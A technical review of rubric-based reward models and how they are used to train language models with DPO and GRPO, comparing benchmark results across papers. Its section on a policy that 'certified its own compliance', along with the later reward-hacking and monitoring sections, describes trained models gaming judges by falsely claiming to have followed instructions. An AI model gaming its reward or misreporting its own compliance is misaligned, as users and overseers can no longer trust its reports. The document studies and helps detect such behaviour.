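On the hardest part of RM-Bench, CDRRM with an untrained 8B judge scores 81.1%, compared with 76.1% for BR-RM and 44.8% for INF-ORM. The generator needs little training data, since 1,000 examples gave an average of 85.6% and 12,000 gave 86.0%.

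Liu and colleagues conclude that good rubrics let the untrained judge use abilities it already had. Another possible explanation is that the generator does the judging. Because it reads both responses, it can work out which is better and write the answer into the rubric, as it did when it required the value $1 + \sqrt{2}$ in the geometry problem. The judge then only has to check which response matches the rubric. That's acceptable if all one wants is the right verdict, but the accuracy is then weak evidence that the rubric describes what makes an answer good.

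Rubrics written for a pair are also awkward to train with. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, and each would need its own rubric. The results might not form a ranking, because response A could beat B on accuracy, B could beat C on clarity, and C could beat A on completeness.

Liu and Wang take the opposite view in their ReVeR paper of October 2026, even though Tianci Liu was a joint first author of OpenRubrics, which popularised rubrics written from contrasts. They mainly object that criteria drawn from responses tend to miss what the responses have in common. Examples are the word limit missing from CDRRM's pipe rubric and the failure of both college answers to name a college.

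They have a second objection, which concerns training. A generator that will see only the prompt can't properly learn to reproduce reasoning that depended on the responses. ReVeR's teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, therefore works with exactly the information that the trained models will have, in a procedure that Liu and Wang call label-blind distillation:

1. The teacher reads the prompt, reasons about what the user needs and how a response could fail, and writes a rubric.
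2. It scores the chosen and the rejected response in separate sessions, without knowing which is which or seeing the other one.
3. The label comes in only now. If the chosen response has the higher score, the example stays, and otherwise it goes. Nothing is rewritten.
4. A 4-billion-parameter generator and judge learn from the examples that remain.

The test kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. In three quarters of the discarded pairs, the wrong response ranked higher, and most of the rest were ties. The label still influences which rubrics the generator learns from, even though it can't influence what a rubric contains. The test kept 83.1% of pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, but only 67.9% from HelpSteer3, which people labelled. The remaining data therefore leans towards preferences that a language model can easily reproduce.

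The next table splits Liu and Wang's eleven test sets into four on instruction following and seven on chat, knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. In the version with reinforcement learning, the generator had additional training on preference labels, so the labels affected its rubrics more directly.

| System | Instruction following | Other | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, with ReVeR's procedure | 53.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
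| Rubric-RM-8B | 55.1% | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 57.3% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| ReVeR | 66.9% | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| ReVeR with reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 68.9% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

ReVeR is the most accurate of the small models overall, with half as many parameters as its rivals. Its whole lead comes from instruction following; on the other seven sets, it matches Rubric-RM and is less accurate than Rubric-ARM. Judges benefit most from running programs when they assess instruction following, and only ReVeR's judge can run them. On pairs built from IFEval, even the untrained Qwen3.5-4B reached 70.7% with ReVeR's procedure, almost the same as the fully trained Rubric-ARM at 70.8%. ReVeR also has a newer base model and a different teacher, and it scores responses separately, so the comparison can't isolate how much it gains from writing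 rubrics without using the responses.

The published cases don't settle it either. For the savings question that left out the interest rate, Rubric-ARM's generator set a hard rule that the response must multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user hadn't mentioned an annual amount. Its judge found that both responses broke the rule and chose the one with a wrong figure because it at least gave a figure. ReVeR's rubric contained no such invented rule. But for the college prompt, Rubric-ARM's first rule was that the response must recommend a college. Failing to recommend one is the kind of shared failure that Liu and Wang expect such systems to overlook. OpenRubrics takes its hard rules from the prompt, so Liu and Wang's main objection applies more to CDRRM than to the systems trained on OpenRubrics.

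A fair test of whether responses improve rubrics would have one teacher write rubrics for the same prompts with and without the responses, then train identical generators and judges on each set. *Chasing the Tail* provides the closest evidence. Its rubrics, first written from the prompt, became more accurate after GPT-4.1 revised them using strong responses. This suggests that responses reveal useful criteria, at least when those criteria are added to a list that already covers the prompt.

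The choice should also depend on how the rubric will be used. A generator that reads both responses can target the decisive difference when the rubric is needed only to compare those two. For a reward that has to score thousands of new responses, it is safer to start from the prompt, add criteria from contrasts only if they remain valid for other responses, and give every response the same rubric. Liu and Wang also found that a more accurate evaluator doesn't necessarily train a better policy, and that ReVeR's extra training moved its rubrics further from those of experts.

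### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Rubric-RM-8B appears in several of these papers with different results:

| Paper | RewardBench, Chat | RewardBench, Chat Hard | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 88.2% | 74.1% | 65.7% (chat part only) |
| CDRRM | 87.3% | 73.0% | 62.2% |
| RIGHTDIFF | 92.2% | 76.2% | 70.0% |

The gap between 62.2% and 70.0% on RM-Bench is larger than many of the improvements these teams report, but it may come from a mix-up. The CDRRM paper leaves blanks for the parts of RewardBench that OpenRubrics doesn't cover, which suggests that its numbers come from an OpenRubrics paper and not from a new run of the model. If so, 62.2% is probably the score for the chat part of RM-Bench, printed in a column for the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured 61.6% on the chat part, and their overall figure is higher mainly because Rubric-RM scored 89.2%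 on safety.

The choice of test sets can even reverse a ranking. Rubric-ARM beats Rubric-RM by 2.4 points in Liu and Wang's comparison, which has no safety section. Chen and colleagues include safety, and in their tests Rubric-RM averages 76.3%, Rubric-ARROW 73.9% and Rubric-ARM 72.2%. Rubric-ARROW and Rubric-ARM, which are jointly trained, do better than Rubric-RM on difficult chat prompts but much worse on safety. On RewardBench's safety section, Rubric-ARM scores 59.3% and Rubric-RM 83.9%. The cause is unclear. A generator that turns a harmful request into a hard rule would penalise a proper refusal, but Rubric-RM also writes its rubrics from the prompt and doesn't have this problem to the same degree.

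Percentages in abstracts are also hard to compare. OpenRubrics' 8.4% is a difference in points, while CDRRM's 5.7% is a relative gain, from 83.5 to 88.3, or 4.8 points. Claims to surpass other models also depend on which models are compared. Chen and colleagues state that RIGHTDIFF, with an average of 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, surpasses all open-source reward models, but their table omits CDRRM, whose 8B version has reported scores of 92.0% and 85.8% on those benchmarks. Anyone choosing between these systems would do better to test them on the same set of pairs, with the responses in both orders, including requests a model ought to refuse.

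## Using derived rubrics to train language models

Developers build rubric generators and judges mainly to train other models. Turning a judge's verdicts into a training signal is simple with DPO and harder with GRPO, and the same judge can produce a sound policy with one method and a badly flawed one with the other.

### From verdicts to a training signal

For DPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the judge picks the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Liu and Wang sample eight responses per prompt, have ReVeR score each one twice, and rescale the averages to between 0 and 1. They keep a pair only if its two scores differ by more than 0.05. A pairwise judge can also select the pair. It can find the best of eight responses in seven comparisons if the winner of each is compared with the next response.

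GRPO needs a number for every response, because it learns from how far each reward lies from the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four responses have rubric scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The values of $A_j$, called advantages, are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely.

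A pairwise judge doesn't give each response its own score. Developers can count how many comparisons each response wins within its group, but a group of six needs 15 comparisons instead of six separate judgments, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. They can also compare every response with one fixed reference answer, but then each response gets only a win or a loss, and the training signal disappears once the policy beats the reference every time.

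### Rubric-RM with DPO

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM only with DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and compared the result with policies trained from the same model with other rewards. InfoBench tests instruction following on open-ended tasks. "Checklists" is the method of Viswanathan and colleagues, and Skywork is a conventional reward model.

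| Reward for DPO | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |

On HealthBench, a version of Rubric-RM trained on science and medical data raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8. The best competing reward, RM-R1-7B, raised it to 22.7.

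Rubric-RM does well on all the benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative is usually small. The ten-point gain on style-controlled Arena-Hard is doubtful. Liu and colleagues took the baseline scores from the checklist paper, and when Liu and Wang later trained the same model with DPO and Rubric-RM, its score went from 53.1 to 52.5. The untrained model's score differs by ten points between the two papers, so the gain may come from a difference in how the tests were run. The improvement on IFEval is more consistent, at 2.2 points in the first paper and 1.9 in the second.

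### Four rewards compared

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of four rewards, once using DPO and once using GRPO. The training set has about 21,600 prompts, a mix of tasks with precise instructions and open-ended chat. Strict IFEval is the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction exactly, and MulDimIF is another instruction-following benchmark. The average also includes IFEval's other measures and the IFBench benchmark.

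| Reward | Strict IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| **DPO** | | | | | |
| Rubric-RM | 72.6 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 73.9 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| ReVeR | 77.1 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| ReVeR with reinforcement learning | 76.7 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
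| **GRPO** | | | | | |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR with reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 57.4 |

ReVeR produced the best policies on average, mainly because they follow precise instructions better. Three of the four averaged benchmarks test this skill, and ReVeR's judge can check such instructions with a program. On Arena-Hard, ReVeR has little or no advantage.

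A judge's preference accuracy poorly predicted the performance of the policy trained with it. Rubric-ARM is 2.4 points more accurate than Rubric-RM on Liu and Wang's test pairs, but its GRPO policy scores 3.3 points lower on average. Xu and colleagues report that Rubric-ARM provides better supervision than earlier methods in both offline and online training. The DPO results support this claim by 0.4 points, but the GRPO results contradict it on every benchmark except Arena-Hard and IFBench.

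Developers can also use the judge without training anything. When ReVeR picked the best of 16 responses from the original model, the average of IFEval's four measures rose by 9.8 points to 85.1, higher than for any of the trained policies. But this requires generating and judging 16 responses for every request.

### A policy that certified its own compliance

The GRPO policy trained with Rubric-ARM has both the largest gain and the largest losses in the table. Its Arena-Hard score rose 9.1 points, but only 2.5 points with style control. Its strict IFEval score fell from 72.1 to 63.4.

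Liu and Wang found that the policy had learned to state that it complied. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. The original model had produced 10 such endings and one explicit claim. The trained policy also opened 117 responses with a heading or a bold line, compared with 17 before training.

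These additions often broke the instructions that the policy claimed to follow. For example, if a user wants an answer entirely in lowercase, a closing line such as "This response uses only lowercase letters" breaks the rule because it starts with a capital. On MulDimIF, the policy failed 63% of the constraints on capitalisation, while the original model failed 4%. IFEval also has a looser score, which tests each response again without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic marks. By that measure the policy scored 75.4 and the original model 74.5, so apart from the added text, the policy could still follow instructions about as well as before.

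A judge that only reads is easy to mislead in this way because it can't count reliably. When it checks whether a response contains 15 p's, the policy's confident statement that there are 15 looks like evidence. Once such statements win a few comparisons, GRPO makes them more frequent, and they can win more. ReVeR's judge gets the count from a program, so a claim in the text can't change it. None of the policies trained with ReVeR made more than two explicit claims on IFEval. But this protection covers only requirements that a program can check. ReVeR's judge also relies on reading to assess clarity or relevance.

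The explanation is plausible, but Liu and Wang didn't test it by deleting the claims and having the judge compare the responses again. Rubric-RM's judge also only reads the responses, but its GRPO policy explicitly claimed compliance just once, even though it failed 34% of the capitalisation constraints. The team trained each policy only once, so another run with Rubric-ARM might turn out differently. DPO with the same judge didn't cause this damage, probably because its training pairs came from the original model, which almost never claimed that its responses complied.

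Other teams have seen similar behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the typical exploits.

### Why fixed rubrics go stale

Derived criteria reflect the faults of whichever models wrote the pairs, but training changes the policy. As the policy learns to meet the listed criteria, it can develop faults that nobody listed. A rubric written from the original model's responses, for example, could hardly have ruled out claims that appeared only once in 541 answers. Also, when every response in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer helps GRPO distinguish between them.

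*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer meets it and stays on topic. Another also meets it but adds that the resulting calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, so training on this rubric doesn't discourage the irrelevant addition.

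The OnlineRubrics method adds criteria at every training step by comparing the current policy's responses with those of a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.

1. The current policy and the control policy each write eight responses to a prompt.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares them in eight pairs. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, including signs that a response is gaming the rubric, and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
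3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the policy's responses on the original and the new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy. At the next step, the list of new criteria starts empty again.

The reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Suppose comparing the two answers adds the criterion "leaves out details unrelated to the question", with a weight of 3. The focused limewater answer still gets the full reward, now 12/12, while the other falls to 9/12, or 0.75, so GRPO can now favor the focused answer.

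Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add missing criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the update direction under the true reward, $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction under the incomplete rubric, and $w_{\text{missing}}$ the weights of the missing criteria, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\ \cdot\ \lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1$$

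The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The second is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding them tightens the limit on the error. The result doesn't cover adding a wrong criterion.

In that case, no human label indicates which response is better, so o3-mini has to decide, and it may decide wrongly. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues present the sentence "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a good feature that the original rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the sentence would reward an error.

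Other additions are clearly useful. For a request to plan a chemical synthesis, experts had written 20 criteria about the reaction steps, hazards and costs. Comparing responses added a criterion against switching languages mid-response. Experts wouldn't normally think to mention this fault, though the instructions had told o3-mini to look for it.

### How much the new criteria helped

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 general prompts and on 1,864 expert science and maths prompts, all with human-written rubrics. The table shows scores from the policies trained on general prompts, except for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores are from the policies trained on expert prompts.

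| Criteria used for the reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus OnlineRubrics, model before training as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
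| Plus OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The team reports gains on AlpacaEval of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone, but only 2.4 to 3.5 points with length controlled. The gains are 3.3 to 4.1 points on Arena-Hard and under two points, or about four questions, on GPQA-Diamond. Human-written rubrics alone raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points but left the length-controlled score unchanged, so longer answers may explain all of that increase.

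The choice of control policy made little difference on these tests. Criteria from comparisons worked much better than criteria from single responses, which fits the idea that comparing responses reveals which qualities matter. The test isn't quite fair, though, because the single responses came from the model before training, so o3-mini never saw how the policy had changed. Some of the advantage may come from using the current policy's responses rather than from comparing two responses. Extracting criteria from the current policy's responses alone would settle this.

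### QUBRIC: fixed rubrics with selected prompts

Fixed rubrics can still work if the prompts suit them. QUBRIC rewrites each prompt to have a definite core answer and keeps its criteria unchanged throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on 8,000 rewritten prompts. Prompt-specific criteria made up 70% of the reward, and general criteria such as safety and factuality made up the other 30%. The last column averages three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which the training data didn't cover.

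| Training | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Unfamiliar reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 | 56.4 |
| Program-checked instructions only | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| QUBRIC | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 | 62.7 |

A reward based only on program checks improved exact compliance but lowered general quality. QUBRIC improved general quality and lost only 1.7 points on IFEval, which measures exact compliance. Its 6.3-point gain on unfamiliar tasks is more convincing than its Arena-Hard scores because those tasks include a test with exact answers, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. All the results on the unfamiliar tasks come from single runs.

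Before training, Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the policy passed 20–50% of the time, so that it had room to improve on every criterion set. Without this filter, the score on hard prompts was 69.7, lower than the starting policy's. Removing the contrast between strong and weak responses lowered the score slightly less, so the choice of prompts mattered at least as much here as how the criteria were derived.

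### MetaRubric: revising criteria during training

OnlineRubrics adds requirements but doesn't repair existing ones. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges often mark a requirement as met when the response ignores it. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the requirement as met.

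In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that could satisfy it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

Such errors can cause GRPO to reinforce a response it should discourage. In the earlier example with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the judge awarded 0.3 of the top score for an action the response never performed. The correct score is 0.5, just below the new average of 0.525. GRPO should have made this response slightly less likely, but because of the judge's error, it reinforced this response more than the other three.

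MetaRubric changes both the scoring and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge rates whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of these ratings counts. A separate small model also answers factual questions using only the policy's response, and its accuracy contributes to the reward. Training runs in stages, with two kinds of revision after each:

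- **Weights.** Criteria of similar importance and function form a group. If $L_g$ is the policy's failure rate on group $g$ and $\bar{L}$ the average over groups, the logarithm of the group's weight changes by $\eta(L_g - \bar{L})$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta$ at 0.5, a group that fails 60% of the time when the average is 40% gains about 11% in weight. Limits prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.
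- **Wording.** A model proposes a clearer version of an ambiguous criterion, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The change takes effect only if it brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judges on other responses and keeps the original meaning.

With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 78.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO. Across three models, the gains over ordinary GRPO ranged from 6.0 to 20.4 points, but MetaRubric beat the best of the newer GRPO variants by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. On HealthBench-Hard, one of these variants scored slightly higher than MetaRubric with Qwen3-4B, at 13.28 against 13.02.

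Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on MetaRubric's final rubric, without further revisions. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 that ordinary GRPO had reached. They suggest that each revision helps because it matches the policy's errors at that stage. This is consistent with the idea that rubrics become less useful as the policy changes, but every result comes from a single run. A rubric revised during training may therefore not be a better general description of a good response.

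### Signs to watch during a run

The training reward is the least useful number for detecting these problems because it keeps rising while the policy exploits the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on medical prompts with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The first two rows of the table come from those runs, the third from QUBRIC and the last two from ReVeR.

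| What to measure | Run with a problem | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly earned credit that three stronger judges all reject | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaks at step 200, then loses a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end |
| Gap between training and validation reward | 0.28–0.31 | 0.07 |
| IFEval responses that explicitly claim compliance | 56 of 541 | 2 of 541 |
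| IFEval gain from ignoring opening and closing lines and emphasis | 12.0 points | 3.7 points |

The first measure counts only criteria that the policy didn't meet at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, so it shows what the policy is currently learning. It needs three strong judges but only a few hundred prompts. The deletion test from MetaRubric requires fewer resources and can check a judge before the run starts.

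These checks need to be repeated throughout the run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that reward hacking sets in late, so a test at an early checkpoint can miss it. To counter this, it proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to get a high reward with a fixed template.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that doesn't require a judge. They sample ten responses per prompt from the policy with the rubric in its context, then compare the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. When the difference stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four of their main runs, this point came within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising until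 the end of training or close to it.

Of these signals, only the compliance counts would reveal that the rubric leaves something out. The medical run with the stronger judge showed no problems on the measures in the first two rows, and judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same kinds of judge compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but also as less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Developers should therefore regularly compare the trained policy with the starting model using judges, ideally including some people, who never see the rubric.

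## Testing whether the rubrics capture what human raters value

The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained scored well on its rubric, but judges who never saw the rubric preferred the starting model. A rubric can likewise lead a judge to the right verdict on every pair it was derived from and still omit most of what people care about. Researchers can't detect this from preference accuracy, so they have begun to compare generated criteria with ones that people write.

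### Three tests that can disagree

The usual test is whether a judge using the rubric picks the response the rater chose. A second test, rubric fidelity, measures how closely the criteria match those human experts write for the same prompt. A third compares the criteria with the reasons raters gave for their choices.

Suppose the rater in the burst-pipe example explained the choice of response A by writing, "It explains more, and I can do what it suggests tonight." An expert who saw only the prompt might require correct physics, a step for the same night and fewer than 80 words. Four invented criteria would then do as follows:

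| Criterion | Predicts the choice | Matches the expert | Matches the rater's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a step for the same night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stays under 80 words | No, both responses do | Yes | No |
| Explains the cause in more detail | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses connected prose | Yes | No | No |

A consistency filter would keep the criterion about connected prose, which nobody valued, and give no credit to the word limit. Even the rater's own sentence isn't certain evidence, because people can make up a justification after choosing.

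### Expert and generated rubrics on the same pairs

The first two tests can be run on the same data using RubricBench, released in March 2026. Zhang and colleagues took its pairs from HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. Two annotators independently drafted yes/no criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. Most of the rubrics have four to six items.

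The team gave each judge model no rubric, a rubric that the same model had written from the prompt, or the experts' rubric. The table shows preference accuracy:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
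| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing the model's rubric with the experts' added 22 to 28 points for every judge. Writing a rubric helped DeepSeek a great deal, but the three models that did best without a rubric gained only 2 or 3 points from writing one.

The gap depends on the kind of prompt. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 11 points on instruction following, where the prompt states most of the requirements, and 28 or 29 on chat and coding. On safety it was 66 points, because generated rubrics led to the right choice only 25.3% of the time. In one safety prompt, the user asked for a detailed description of a real celebrity's headless body. The experts' rubric required a short, respectful refusal, while the model's rubric required sensory detail and so favoured the response that complied. But safety prompts make up only 7% of the benchmark and account for fewer than 5 of the 27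 points in Gemini's overall gap.

The model's rubric for the SQL converter failed in a more ordinary way. It didn't address whether handling "all the cases" was possible, so a judge that applied it perfectly would still reject the honest response as incomplete.

Using more computation to generate and revise rubrics didn't help. When the team sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Repeated revision left Gemini between 58.0% and 58.6%. By contrast, two randomly chosen items from the experts' rubrics gave 75.4%, and up to eight items gave 85.3%. A model that overlooks a criterion, such as whether the task is possible, probably overlooks it in the extra samples too.

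Perhaps the rubrics were fine and the judge models applied them badly. To check, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric:

| Evaluator | Experts' rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People lost 31 points with the generated rubrics and Gemini lost 29, so most of the problem lies in the criteria. The 9-point difference between people and Gemini on the experts' rubrics is a rough estimate of how much a judge loses by misapplying good criteria. It's a pity that nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, because an unaided score of 90% would mean the generated rubrics misled people, whereas 60% would mean they merely failed to help.

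The gap is also partly due to how the team chose the pairs. They looked for pairs in which the worse response seems better, which is why, without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

The comparison is also weak evidence about generators trained on preference pairs. The entry called OpenRubric is a general-purpose model that followed an OpenRubrics-style prompt and wrote its criteria from the instruction alone, not the generator that Liu and colleagues trained. Liu and Wang did test that generator with its own judge, and it was no better. Rubric-RM-8B picked the right response in 47.7% of RubricBench's chat pairs and 53.7% of its instruction-following pairs.

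### Matching the experts' criteria

Accuracy doesn't show which criteria are missing. For that, Zhang and colleagues had a model compare every generated criterion with every expert criterion for the same prompt. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the generated rubric contains, and precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert's. F1 combines the two:

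$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the experts wrote five criteria and a generated rubric has ten, two of which match different expert criteria, then recall is 40%, precision is 20% and F1 is 27%.

The OpenRubrics-style prompt produced about 15 criteria per rubric. These covered 47.5% of the experts' criteria, but 72.6% of the prompt's criteria matched none of the experts'. RocketEval, a method that writes short checklists, averaged 4.4 criteria, which covered 35.4% of the experts' criteria, and 54.1% of its criteria were unmatched. RocketEval matched the experts' criteria better than Auto-Rubric did, with an F1 of 38.3 compared with 28.3, but this had no visible effect on the first test, where their preference accuracies with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge were 56.6% and 56.8%.

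Liu and Wang applied the same matching procedure to trained generators, using 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts from RubricBench. No judge took part, so the scores depend only on the rubrics:

| Generator | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: F1 | Instructions: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 28.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
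| Rubric-ARM-8B | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 31.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR with reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

The two generators that learned from contrasts between responses match the experts' rubrics less closely than ReVeR, which learned from rubrics written from the prompt alone. They cover almost as many of the experts' criteria as ReVeR does, so the difference is mainly in precision. On chat, four out of five criteria from Rubric-RM match none of the experts' criteria.

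Some of those extra criteria are surely noise, like the rule about connected prose. Others may be qualities that raters responded to but nobody would think of before reading the responses. The test counts both as errors. It also particularly favors ReVeR, because the experts, like ReVeR, wrote their criteria from the instruction alone. ReVeR's different base model and teacher may account for part of its lead. The result is decent evidence that ReVeR's rubrics resemble what experts would write in advance, but much weaker evidence that contrasts lead a generator away from what raters value.

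### Better predictions from less faithful rubrics

The last row of the table is easier to interpret because both versions of ReVeR have the same base model and judge. Reinforcement learning on preference labels raised average preference accuracy by one point but lowered F1 by 5.1 points on chat and 8.2 on instruction following.

Many of the criteria that disappeared from the instruction-following rubrics were plain requirements of the prompt, such as writing entirely in Spanish, using only capital letters, putting exactly six asterisks before the summary, or following the rhyme scheme of a limerick. General praise replaced them. On chat, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%.

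Any harm to accuracy should be greatest where the match fell furthest. Liu and Wang picked out the prompts on which F1 had dropped by at least 15 points. Accuracy with the new rubrics was higher on the 100 chat prompts in this group (60.7% against 57.7%) but lower on the 39 instruction-following prompts (55.6% against 59.8%). With so few prompts, neither difference is strong evidence on its own.

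A second analysis of the retrained version fits the same pattern, though. On instruction following, it picked the right response 37.0% of the time when its rubric covered none of the experts' criteria, 63.6% when it covered two and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria the rubric covered. Gemini 3 Flash reached 82.1% on chat with the complete expert rubrics, so the flat chat accuracy doesn't show that the experts' criteria are irrelevant to the raters' choices. A rubric that covers two of six criteria may leave out the one that decides between the two responses, and ReVeR's 4-billion-parameter judge may not apply the rubric well.

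The matching procedure may also explain part of the fall in F1. For the prompt "how to drink water", one expert criterion asks for a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted the older rubric's requirement that the answer be organised, coherent and easy to follow. It rejected the newer rubric's requirement that the answer be "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed" without specialised knowledge. Neither requirement mentions steps, and I doubt many readers would judge them differently. Reinforcement learning also made ReVeR add more examples to its criteria, and hard rules with an example matched 37.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for those without.

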